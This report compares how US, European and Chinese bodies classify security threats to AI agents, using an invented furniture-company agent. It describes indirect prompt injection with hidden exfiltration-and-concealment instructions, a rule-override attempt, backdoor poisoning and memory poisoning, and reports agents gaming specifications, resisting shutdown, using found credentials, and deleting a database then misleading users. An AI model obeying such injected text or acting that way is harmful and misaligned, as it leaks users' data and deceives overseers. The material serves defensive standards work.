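# How Chinese, European and American bodies classify security threats to AI agents

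## AI agents, the attacks on them, and the bodies that classify those attacks

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through tools, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions with text, an agent can search a file store, run code or send a message, then use the results to decide what to do next. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the definition is still loose.

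An attacker who fools an AI agent may gain access to files, whereas fooling a chatbot usually just produces a bad answer. Standards bodies have responded with threat classifications (also called taxonomies), which sort possible attacks or failures into named categories. The main ones come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) in the United States, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC in Europe, and the TC260 committee in China. These classifications overlap considerably, but they do not all cover the same kind of thing, and only some have any legal force.

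### The agent loop

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model. The software uses the model's output to choose and call a function, then puts the result into the next prompt. Developers call this software the harness. It handles the tools, the memory and the order of events, and leaves the reasoning to the model.

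In an invented example, a furniture company gives its purchasing manager an office agent that can read her mail, search the shared drive and send files. She types, "Go through the new mail and send the suppliers whatever they've asked for." The agent then repeats the steps below several times, until it judges the job done.

| Step | What happens in the office | Where an attacker can enter |
|---|---|---|
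| Before the loop starts | The company picks a model and installs tools | Tampered training data, a tampered model or a tampered tool |
| Read input | The agent takes in its standing instructions, the manager's request and its own notes | A user types hostile instructions |
| Plan | The model decides to open the inbox | Only indirectly, through text already in the prompt or a model that someone tampered with earlier |
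| Call a tool | The mail program runs the model's command | A compromised tool, or permissions wider than the job needs |
| Read the result | The text of twelve mails joins the prompt | Hostile instructions or a doctored attachment in one of the mails |
| Store memory | The agent notes that Lindqvist Timber gets the price list every quarter | A false note that steers later work |

Most of these weaknesses exist because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. By the time the office agent plans its second step, the manager's request and twelve other people's emails are in one stretch of text, and nothing reliably separates what the model should obey from what it should only read. Developers train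 models to rank instructions by their source, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not eliminate the flaw.

Tools and memory each add risks. A compromised tool can run malicious code, and it can also give the model instructions because its output goes straight into the prompt. Memory can make an attack last longer. If a hostile email gets the agent to note a "new address for contracts", the agent may keep using that address long after someone has deleted the email. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate type of attack, memory poisoning. In its introduction to agent security, Google uses a similar diagram of an agent's parts and identifies the risks that apply to each.

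### The basic attacks

Prompt injection comes in two forms, which differ in who writes the hostile text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to make the model act against its intended use. For example, a temporary worker with access to the office agent might tell it that its earlier rules no longer apply and that it should email him the salary file. A jailbreak, which is a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals, belongs to the same category.

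In indirect prompt injection, the attacker does not interact with the agent directly but places instructions in a document, a web page or other data that the model later reads and follows. For example, Lindqvist Timber, or someone posing as Lindqvist Timber, emails to ask for the price list. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the email also contains instructions to find every file with "tender" in its name, send it to a given address and leave this out of the summary. The manager is harmed although she has done nothing wrong. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which researchers disclosed in 2025, worked in a similar way. Vassilev and colleagues describe several refinements. An attacker can encode the instructions so that a human reader would not recognise them, or use the email only to direct the agent to a web page that holds the rest. The attacker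 can also instruct the agent to send copies of the email to everyone in the address book, so that it spreads as a worm.

Nobody has a complete defence. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that existing measures did not fully protect against every technique, and suggested that designers assume some injections will get through. In June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum similarly advised against relying on detection alone, and recommended hard limits on the agent's tools that no text in the prompt can override.

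Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Suppose the company trains its agent further on two years of archived mail, so that it learns the house style and who usually gets what. A supplier who knows this can plant long quoted threads in the archive, in which any request containing the words "as per the Malmö terms" receives the full contract file. If the agent learns this pattern, the phrase becomes the trigger for a backdoor that the supplier can use at any time. The same attack can work on the collections of web text used to train general-purpose models. Publishers often distribute these collections as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and change what is on them.

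Schemes differ on what counts as data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues define it as tampering with training data, and so does ETSI in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Some other schemes also include tampering with data that the agent looks up while it works, such as planting a document on the shared drive. Vassilev and colleagues classify that case as indirect prompt injection.

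Model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained component that others build on. The furniture company downloaded its model instead of making its own. An attacker who offers a tampered model for download can reach everyone who adopts it. The company cannot count on its own training to remove the tampering, because researchers have found backdoors that survive further training by downstream users, including training meant to make the model safer.

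In model evasion, the attacker crafts an input that makes a model err, without giving it any instructions. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. For example, if the company uses a small model to check every attachment for malware before the agent opens it, an attacker could make small changes to a malicious invoice until the model passes it. The best-known cases involve images, such as slightly altered stop signs that a vision system mistakes for speed limit signs.

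In tool misuse, the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reproduces OWASP's short summary, which attributes tool misuse to ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. Only poisoned inputs require an attacker. The manager's request was ambiguous because she told the agent to send suppliers whatever they had asked for, and a supplier who asked for a rival's quotation might well get it.

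These attacks do more damage when an agent has more permissions than it needs. Excess permission breaks the rule of least privilege, which NIST's online glossary describes as restricting access to the minimum that the assigned task requires. The office agent needs only price lists and catalogues, but the IT department gave it the whole shared drive because that was quicker. As a result, a hostile email can make it leak the tender files rather than just a price list.

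The Frontier Model Forum borrows a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison, who named three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The office agent has all three, and removing any one of them would stop the Lindqvist attack. The company could let the agent process mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from sensitive files, or allow it to send only to approved recipients. Each restriction would make the agent less useful. For example, an agent that can write only to approved recipients cannot reply to a new supplier.

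### Threats, vulnerabilities, risks and controls

People use the words "threat", "vulnerability", "risk" and "control" interchangeably in everyday speech, and security documents sometimes do too. NIST's glossary gives workable definitions. A threat is a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through its information systems. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Risk combines how bad the event would be with how likely it is. A control, listed in the glossary as "security control", is a safeguard or countermeasure.

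In the furniture company, the threat is that someone sends an email with hidden instructions. The vulnerabilities are the model's tendency to follow text it should only read and the agent's access to the whole drive. The risk depends on what the drive holds and how many people want it. A rule that the manager must approve any file sent outside the company is a control. If the same email reaches a firm whose agent can open only the canteen menu, the threat and the model's weakness are unchanged, but the risk is close to zero.

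These meanings vary more than they appear to. NIST's glossary collects more than twenty wordings for "threat" from its own publications and related government documents. It lists "negative risk" as a synonym, and one wording defines a threat as the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which is only half of what other entries call risk. If one agency's documents vary this much, five bodies working in several languages are unlikely to be more consistent.

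A classification can sort by threat, vulnerability, risk or control, and the same incident can be classified correctly in each way. In a scheme based on threats, the Lindqvist leak would go under indirect prompt injection. In one based on vulnerabilities, it would go under the mixing of instructions and data, or under excess permission. A scheme based on risks might have a heading for the loss of confidential files, ranked against other losses. In one based on controls, the leak would go in the section that covers permissions or human approval.

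Lists of attacks, risks and controls are hard to match in a crosswalk, a table that states how each category of one scheme relates to the categories of another. Excess permission, for example, is not an attack, so a strict list of attacks has no row for it. A list of risks may include it only as a cause of something else, and a list of controls includes its opposite, least privilege. A reader who compared only the headings would think that one of the schemes had left it out.

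A scheme's label does not always show what kind of thing it classifies. OWASP calls the entries in its agent list security risks, but the first, Agent Goal Hijack, describes something an attacker does. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from agencies in five English-speaking countries, makes the distinction more carefully by listing threats, vulnerabilities and risks separately in its scope.

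Definitions of a threat also differ on whether it needs an attacker. NIST's glossary definition does not require one. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, by Vassilev and colleagues, requires an attacker and so excludes design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. If the office agent misreads an honest request and mails the tender files to the wrong firm, the error fits the glossary definition but falls outside the taxonomy. Whether a scheme requires an attacker also determines where it can put loss of control, which means an AI system acting outside what its operators intend or can stop, with or without an outside attacker.

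### Lists of threats and lists of requirements

ETSI's standard is a list of requirements rather than a list of threats. Under one provision, developers and operators "shall" give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and shall assess the risk of granting them. ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

An assessor can check a provision like that by opening the office agent's settings and comparing its permissions with its job. An assessor cannot check off "indirect prompt injection" this way, because the name of a threat does not specify how much defence is enough. Requirements and threats also do not match one to one. Limiting permissions reduces the damage from a hostile email, a poisoned model or a careless request, while defending against a hostile email also requires testing, logging and perhaps human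 approval. A set of requirements can therefore protect against a threat it does not mention, or mention a threat without including any measure that would stop it.

### The five bodies

| Body | Who runs it | Who drafts | Legal force of its documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | The US Department of Commerce | Its staff, with co-authors from universities, companies and other governments | Voluntary |
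| OWASP | A non-profit foundation based in the United States | Volunteers worldwide | Voluntary |
| ETSI | A non-profit association registered in France | Experts from its members, in a committee called Securing Artificial Intelligence | Voluntary; a standard can support an EU law if the EU cites it |
| CEN-CENELEC | Two associations of national standards bodies, based in Brussels | Experts from those national bodies, in a joint committee on AI | Voluntary; its AI standards are meant to support the EU AI Act |
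| TC260 | The Chinese state, through its standards and internet regulators | Companies, research institutes, universities and public agencies | From voluntary guides to mandatory standards, which are law |

Where a body is based is a poor guide to who writes its documents. OWASP (2025) calls its generative AI project a global initiative, and more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners worked on its list for agents. American and Chinese companies belong to ETSI, and the national standards bodies of non-EU countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey belong to CEN and CENELEC. One of the six people who wrote NIST's taxonomy worked at the UK's AI Security Institute.

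The documents differ more in legal force than in authorship. According to a footnote in the NIST taxonomy, the document creates no legal requirement and no defence under any law. In Europe, a voluntary standard can gain legal weight if the EU cites it in its Official Journal. It then becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching parts of the law. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show compliance itself. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, this matters most for high-risk AI systems, whose uses are subject to the Act's strictest product duties.

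Because ETSI's document is a "European Standard", national standards bodies had to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own by 30 September 2026. That status put no duty on the furniture company.

In China a single committee, TC260, works on both mandatory and voluntary documents, and a document's code shows its status. GB marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a recommended standard and GB/Z a guidance document. TC260 also issues voluntary practice guides. A regulator or customer can still insist on any of the non-mandatory documents, just as a customer anywhere can write a NIST or OWASP document into a contract.

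## NIST: sorting attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge

NIST's taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and what the attacker wants, can control and knows. Vassilev and colleagues drew these five criteria from research on adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on the way AI systems learn from data. The taxonomy does not cover ordinary cyberattacks. For example, it covers a theft of files if a plug-in for the office agent returns text that tricks the model into sending them, but not if the plug-in contains malware that copies them by itself.

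### Predictive and generative systems

The taxonomy has one part for predictive AI, which sorts or scores things (as a spam filter does), and another for generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. The parts overlap because an attacker can poison the training data of either kind, but evasion falls mainly under predictive AI and prompt injection mainly under generative AI.

The furniture company's office agent runs on a generative model, while a small predictive model checks attachments for malware. One doctored invoice could get past the malware check and also carry hidden instructions for the agent, so classifying that single attack would require entries from both the predictive and generative halves of NIST's taxonomy.

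### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

Three of the attacker's goals apply to both halves. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from getting timely use of the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it is meant to produce. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information. Security specialists usually call this a breach of confidentiality, but Vassilev and colleagues note that their field uses "privacy" more broadly. A leak of tender files counts as a privacy compromise even if the files contain no personal information.

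The generative AI half of the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used, for example with a jailbreak. The taxonomy does not specify which uses an owner should forbid, because the same techniques work whatever the restriction is.

Capabilities describe what the attacker can access or change. NIST lists four for generative systems. Training data control lets attackers add or change the examples the model learns from, and model control lets them change the model itself. Query access lets them send the model prompts, as the temporary worker can. Resource control lets them change documents, web pages or other material that the model reads while it works, and anyone who can email the purchasing manager has it. The list for predictive systems is longer and includes control of the source code and of the data given to the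 finished model.

NIST also sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model, from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything, to black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge of a commercial model, but testers use white-box attacks to see how a system performs in the worst case. Attackers can also succeed without full knowledge of a closed model, because researchers have developed attacks on models with downloadable weights and then used them successfully on closed ones.

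### Placing one email

The Lindqvist email from the previous section is an attack on a generative system during deployment. The attacker has resource control and probably no inside knowledge of the model, so the attack is black-box. The attacker's goal depends on the instructions in the hidden text.

| Hidden instruction | Attacker's goal | Entry in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Send the tender files to an outside address | Privacy compromise | Compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) |
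| Coax the manager into revealing something, then pass it on | Privacy compromise | Leaking information from user interactions (NISTAML.036) |
| Leave rival suppliers out of the price summary | Integrity violation | Misaligned outputs (NISTAML.027) |
| Carry out a long, pointless task before answering | Availability breakdown | Time-consuming background tasks (NISTAML.017) |

All four are also indirect prompt injection, which has its own number, NISTAML.015, and appears in the index under three goals. A security team that logged the email only as "015" would record how the attacker got in but not the attacker's goal.

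The numbering and names can also mislead anyone building a crosswalk. Model poisoning has three numbers, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain. The index lists "Supply chain attacks" beside the attacker's goals, although a supply chain is a route, not a goal. The number for time-consuming background tasks appears in the body but not in the index. "Misaligned outputs" covers output that an attacker has caused, although the name suggests a model pursuing its own aims. In June 2025 NIST posted a notice that the index's first page contains an error, which it plans to fix in a later revision.

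### Agents in the 2025 edition and the 2026 draft

The 2025 edition has about half a page specifically on agents and gives them no category in the index. Vassilev and colleagues treat an agent as combining weaknesses found in simpler applications. Some applications act on a model's output without a human checking it, and some feed the model outside text while it runs. An agent does both, so the same attacks apply to it, with worse consequences. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues considered security research on agents to be at an early stage.

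On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft of the next edition, numbered SP 2400-102 E2026, and invited comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) said the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a new index for those attacks alone. The draft uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the 2025 edition had "AI", a change NIST also made in its other publications from that autumn. In the abstract, Vassilev and colleagues still sort attacks by type of system, stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition remains the final version while the draft is out for comment.

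### Where agents strain the scheme

The taxonomy works best when one attacker does one thing to one model. The memory attack from the previous section has more steps. Ten days after the office agent notes the false address for contracts, the manager asks it to send a signed contract to Lindqvist Timber, and the agent sends it to the attacker. The false note is an integrity violation and the leak is a privacy compromise. Both labels are correct, but they don't show that the note led to the leak, or that someone could have deleted the note from the agent's memory during those ten days.

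The labels are harder to apply when a second agent is involved. Suppose the office agent takes a false bank account from the attacker's email and passes it to the accounting agent, which pays an invoice into it. The accounting agent has read only a message from a legitimate agent, and nothing that the attacker wrote. "Resource control" describes the attacker's control over the original email well enough, but it poorly describes a message that another agent wrote. An assessor also has to decide whether the attacked system is the agent that acted on the email or the one that paid the invoice.

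The scale of knowledge also fits poorly, because it mostly measures what the attacker knows about the model. That knowledge does help, since researchers have used optimisation to craft more reliable injections. But whoever wrote the Lindqvist email would probably gain more from learning that the agent can open the whole shared drive and that nobody approves the files it sends out.

Agents can also cause harm without an attack. For example, one agent might order more oak whenever stock runs low while another cuts prices whenever sales are slow. Each stays within its permissions, but together they empty the purchasing budget. Because there is no attacker, an assessor could not classify this failure by goal, capabilities or knowledge.

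MITRE ATLAS, a public database run by the American non-profit MITRE, describes sequences of steps better. It sorts attacker behaviour observed in real incidents or demonstrated in security exercises, and is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older database of ordinary cyberattacks. Its main headings, called tactics, are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting in, staying in, collecting data and sending it out. Each tactic is divided into techniques, the methods for achieving it. In ATLAS, the contract theft would be a chain of prompt injection, tampering with the agent's memory, and sending data out through the agent's own mail tool. In October 2025 MITRE added a group of techniques aimed at agents, developed with the security company Zenity. Relying on observed behaviour keeps speculation out, but it also means that a new kind of attack usually enters the database after somebody has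 carried it out. ATLAS covers only behaviour by an adversary, so the oak and the discounts don't fit there either.

### The request for information: harm from a model nobody attacked

NIST took up the missing case in January 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its unit for advanced AI, published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public call for evidence with a deadline of 9 March. The request names three kinds of risk:

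- adversarial attacks during training or use, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection
- backdoors that someone has deliberately placed in a model
- harmful behaviour by an uncompromised model, meaning one that nobody has tampered with or tricked.

NIST's examples of the last kind are models that pursue misaligned objectives and models that engage in specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. For instance, an office agent told to reduce the number of unanswered emails to zero might delete them. CAISI still describes the possible damage in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. All three can be lost without an attacker, so CAISI could widen the list of causes without adding a new kind of harm.

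CAISI also limited its request to evidence about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded chatbots, general questions about generative AI, people's use of agents to attack others, and flaws that agents share with other software, such as a faulty login system. Respondents could describe three subjects that the 2025 taxonomy barely covers: threats that arise only among several agents, the risks of agents dealing with outsiders' systems, and ways to undo an unwanted series of actions. CAISI also had its own measurements of agent hijacking, which showed that the risk was real.

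NIST received more than 80 substantive responses, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*. Respondents mostly wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of building new ones, and they ranked indirect prompt injection as the top threat. Several argued that the model cannot guard itself. Perplexity's response, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is based on experience with agents that have millions of users. Perplexity was among those asking for at least one safeguard outside the model that works by fixed rules, such as a limit to approved recipients. Two other respondents cited research in which attackers who adapted to the defences beat them more than 90% of the time.

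Other responses dealt with damage that happens without an attack. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, cited research on models resisting shutdown. Docusign, which sells electronic signature software, described an agent renewing a million-dollar contract without a human checkpoint. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Much of NIST's standard definition concerns damage done "without lawful authority", but the office agent is authorised to use the shared drive.

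*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which CAISI published in May, reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worry about security is holding back their adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. The responses are good evidence of what the industry wants from NIST, but weaker evidence of how common each threat is, because the respondents chose to write in and some sell the products they recommended. Okta, for example, sells identity software and asked NIST to treat agents as "first-class digital identities".

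### Incidents that an agent starts

By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had defined the case that Anthropic and Microsoft had raised. The definition appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take them.

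A footnote applies this to prompt injection. An agent that obeys a hostile email is following instructions, so the injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The Lindqvist leak therefore stays in the attack taxonomy. If the agent finds an administrator's password on the shared drive and uses it to finish a job faster, that could be a control incident, and the taxonomy has no entry for it. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the AI system as the source of a control incident, and a system or its information as the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server without being instructed to.

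The two definitions fit together well, but they may not cover the misread request from the previous section. It falls outside the taxonomy, and it may not be a control incident either, because the agent was trying to do what the manager wanted. That depends on whether "don't send tenders to strangers" was an implicit policy, since the definition of a control incident includes implicit policies.

Besides these definitions, the document sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparation to public reporting, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They include limiting network access to approved destinations, watching for channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights, and testing controls before relying on them. The document also advises operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in a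 system's configuration.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting in May of more than 400 people. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and lists updating NIST's general guide to incident response among the next steps.

### Work that selects controls

Most of NIST's other work on agents starts from the defender's side. The table gives the stage each project has reached, with the date.

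| Project | Stage and date | Classifies threats or selects controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack taxonomy | Final edition, March 2025; draft of the next, November 2026 | Classifies attacks |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Launched February 2026 | Neither; a programme of standards work and research |
| SP 800-53 control overlays | Concept paper, August 2025; outline for predictive AI, January 2026 | Selects controls |
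| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Selects and ranks security outcomes |
| Agent identity | Concept paper, February 2026; second post in a blog series, October 2026 | Develops controls on identity and access |
| Key practices on control incidents | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Defines one kind of incident, then selects controls |

ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three parts of the initiative: support for industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies; support for open-source protocols that agents can share; and research on agent security and identity. The goal of American leadership in standards bodies has drawn the most political attention. *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, presents the whole project as a bid for American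 dominance in the technology. The initiative doesn't bind companies, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early because standards of this kind can end up in purchasing requirements and supervisors' expectations.

SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay is a selection from it, adjusted for a particular use. NIST's 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays for AI, including one for organisations using a single agent and one for those using several. The furniture company would start with the single-agent overlay and need the multi-agent one once its purchasing and accounting agents began exchanging messages. Having separate overlays helps address a problem that the 2025 taxonomy does not cover, which is that a permission that is safe for one agent may be unsafe when another agent can send it requests. Federal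 agencies already have to use SP 800-53, so a finished overlay would matter more to them than to a private firm.

At a higher level, the Cyber AI Profile sets priorities for the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, such as knowing what systems an organisation has or being able to recover after an incident. It does this in three areas: protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Organisations still have to choose the controls to achieve each outcome. The profile treats prompt injection as a reason to prioritise some outcomes and does not give it a fixed place in a hierarchy of attacks.

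The identity paper covers the simpler question of who is acting. If the office agent logs in with the manager's account, the file server cannot distinguish her requests from the agent's, and IT cannot cut off one without the other. Giving the agent its own identity would let the company limit its permissions, trace its actions and revoke its access, but would not stop a hostile email from misleading the agent. Comments on the paper closed on 2 April 2026. Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) continued NIST's public discussion of the subject in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

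### The allied guidance: five groups of risk

The cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 30 April 2026 in the United States and 1 May in Australia. The guidance is for organisations deciding whether and how to use agents, and it sorts risks by what can go wrong in such a deployment. It has no legal force of its own.

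| Risk group | In the furniture company | Closest match in NIST's work |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent can open the whole shared drive | Controls for least privilege; no entry in the taxonomy |
| Design and configuration | IT connects an outside tool without checking it | Supply chain attacks, if someone has tampered with the tool |
| Behaviour | The agent clears the inbox by deleting unanswered mail | Uncompromised models in CAISI's request |
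| Structure | A mistake by the office agent spreads to the accounting agent | CAISI's questions about systems of several agents |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct why the tender files went out | Work on agent identity; evidence collection in the key practices |

Only part of this list would fit into the 2025 taxonomy, because most of the problems can arise without an attacker. The guidance is therefore more useful to the company before it installs anything, because the IT department can go through the five groups and find the excess permissions without first imagining who might exploit them.

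The groups are less useful for classifying an attack afterwards. The Lindqvist leak involved excess privilege and a poor configuration, and if the logs are bad, it is also an accountability problem. Two analysts could reasonably put it in different groups, and a count of incidents by group could include it three times. With NIST's taxonomy, they could describe more precisely what the attacker did, but not why the agent had access to the tender files.

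## OWASP: ranked lists of risks and a severity score

OWASP writes its lists for people who build or run applications and must decide which security problems to deal with first. Its two AI lists most relevant to agents are the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models (LLMs), the type of model behind chatbots, and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers agents. A separate OWASP project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), gives individual flaws a severity score.

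According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary from a company that sells application security tools, OWASP's LLM list covers a model that serves as one component of an application, while its agentic list covers a model that uses tools and memory to take actions that affect other systems. The furniture company would need both lists, because the office agent's model is a component when it summarises a mail for the manager and an actor when it sends a file to a supplier.

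### How OWASP builds a top ten

The agentic list, released on 9 December 2025, grew out of guidance that OWASP's volunteers had been publishing since that February. OWASP says the contributors included security researchers, technology companies and organisations that use agents. They published a draft, received thousands of comments and had a board of experts review the text. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, lists Airbus, JPMorgan, the pest control company Rentokil and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre among the participants in the consultation.

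Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the entries "are not theoretical risks", and named an incident or a demonstrated attack for six of the ten. Neither their post nor OWASP's press release gives a vote or a score behind the order of the entries, so the third is not necessarily more dangerous than the seventh.

The ranking of the 2026 LLM list has a clearer basis. It combines a vote by practitioners, which earlier editions also used, with records of incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company that interviewed several people about the list, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one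 quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the practitioners' judgement.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but the incident data cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if the problem were rare. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that attackers' injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them, which is somewhat at odds with OWASP's explanation.

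Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. Because of the weighting, it rose only from ninth to seventh. A team that cares more about recorded harm than expert opinion could reasonably rank it higher.

A rank also describes an average application, and most applications differ from the average. Sotiropoulos lists the entries that owners of different kinds of agent should focus on. For an assistant built into office software, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, these are goal hijacking, memory poisoning and misplaced human trust. For a network of agents belonging to several organisations, the first two on his list are insecure messages between agents and cascading failures, which OWASP numbers seventh and eighth.

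### The ten entries for agents

The table follows Sotiropoulos's account of each mechanism. Most of the examples are his too, and some of them are scenarios, not recorded incidents.

| Entry | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker hides a new goal in something the agent reads, such as an email, a PDF or another agent's output. The agent then plans around that goal. | The Lindqvist email; EchoLeak |
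| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully while staying within its permissions, often because an attacker has influenced its choice of tool or the details of the command. | An agent that someone has asked to "clean old items" deletes valid records and mails out their contents. |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Passwords or access tokens pass to a task or an agent that should not have them. | A coding agent's access token leaks to a less trusted agent, which an attacker uses to make private code public. |
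| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads outside tools, prompts or other agents while it runs, and trusts them without checking. | A tool's output suggests further steps, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Untrusted text leads the agent to write or run harmful code. | Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, runs a script because a web page tells it to. |
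| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false information in the agent's notes or in the documents it looks things up in, and this steers later tasks. | Text planted in the memory of Google's Gemini affects its answers weeks later. |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages without checking who sent them or whether anyone has altered them. | An attacker registers a fake agent under a copy of a real one's description and receives its instructions. |
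| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault or hostile event spreads through connected agents as each acts on the output of the one before. | A false alarm leads a chain of security agents to shut down a healthy network. |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An attacker relies on the agent's confident wording to get a person to approve something harmful. | A finance worker approves a fraudulent payment because the assistant reports that it has checked the policy. |
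| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose, through compromise or through gradual drift with no attacker, and acts on its own. | A coding agent on the Replit platform deletes a production database and then gives misleading answers about it. |

The codes are safer to cite than the names, which vary between sources. OWASP's launch press release called the first entry "Agent Behavior Hijacking", while the post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues called it "Agent Goal Hijack". Sotiropoulos's slides use both "Memory & Context Injection" and "Memory & Context Poisoning" for ASI06. Small differences like these cause trouble in a crosswalk. OWASP now maintains one, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which connects 51 vulnerabilities with 25 outside frameworks.

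ASI06 also covers documents that the agent looks up while it works, which NIST's definition of data poisoning leaves out.

The list is voluntary, but Sotiropoulos describes an "Adoption Challenge" in which OWASP offers recognition and certification to organisations that put it into practice. OWASP (2026) also announced in September 2026 that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard deals with enforcing limits while an agent is running, which a list of risks cannot do.

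### The longer list of threats

Before the top ten, OWASP published *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, a longer list numbered from T1. Tech Jack Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* sets out fifteen of its entries. OWASP wrote the longer list for threat modelling, in which a team goes through a design and asks what could go wrong at each point. A list of ten is easier to remember and to present to a board, but it has to combine or omit several threats.

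Judging by their names, some threats carried over almost unchanged. Tool Misuse (T2) corresponds to ASI02, and Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation (T6) to ASI01. Others became part of broader categories. ASI06 covers Memory Poisoning (T1) and adds the agent's immediate context, while ASI03 covers Privilege Compromise (T3) and adds identity. ASI08 extends Cascading Hallucination Attacks (T5) from false statements that spread to any fault that spreads. Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors (T7) is closest to Rogue Agents.

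Resource Overload (T4) has no entry of its own in the agentic top ten. If an attacker emails the office agent a long, pointless task, the closest entry is Unbounded Consumption, in the LLM top ten. A team that used only the agentic list could overlook the cost of an agent that never stops running.

OWASP released version 1.1 of the threat list with the top ten to align the two. The longer threat list remains the better starting point for designing a new agent, because it separates problems that the top ten combines.

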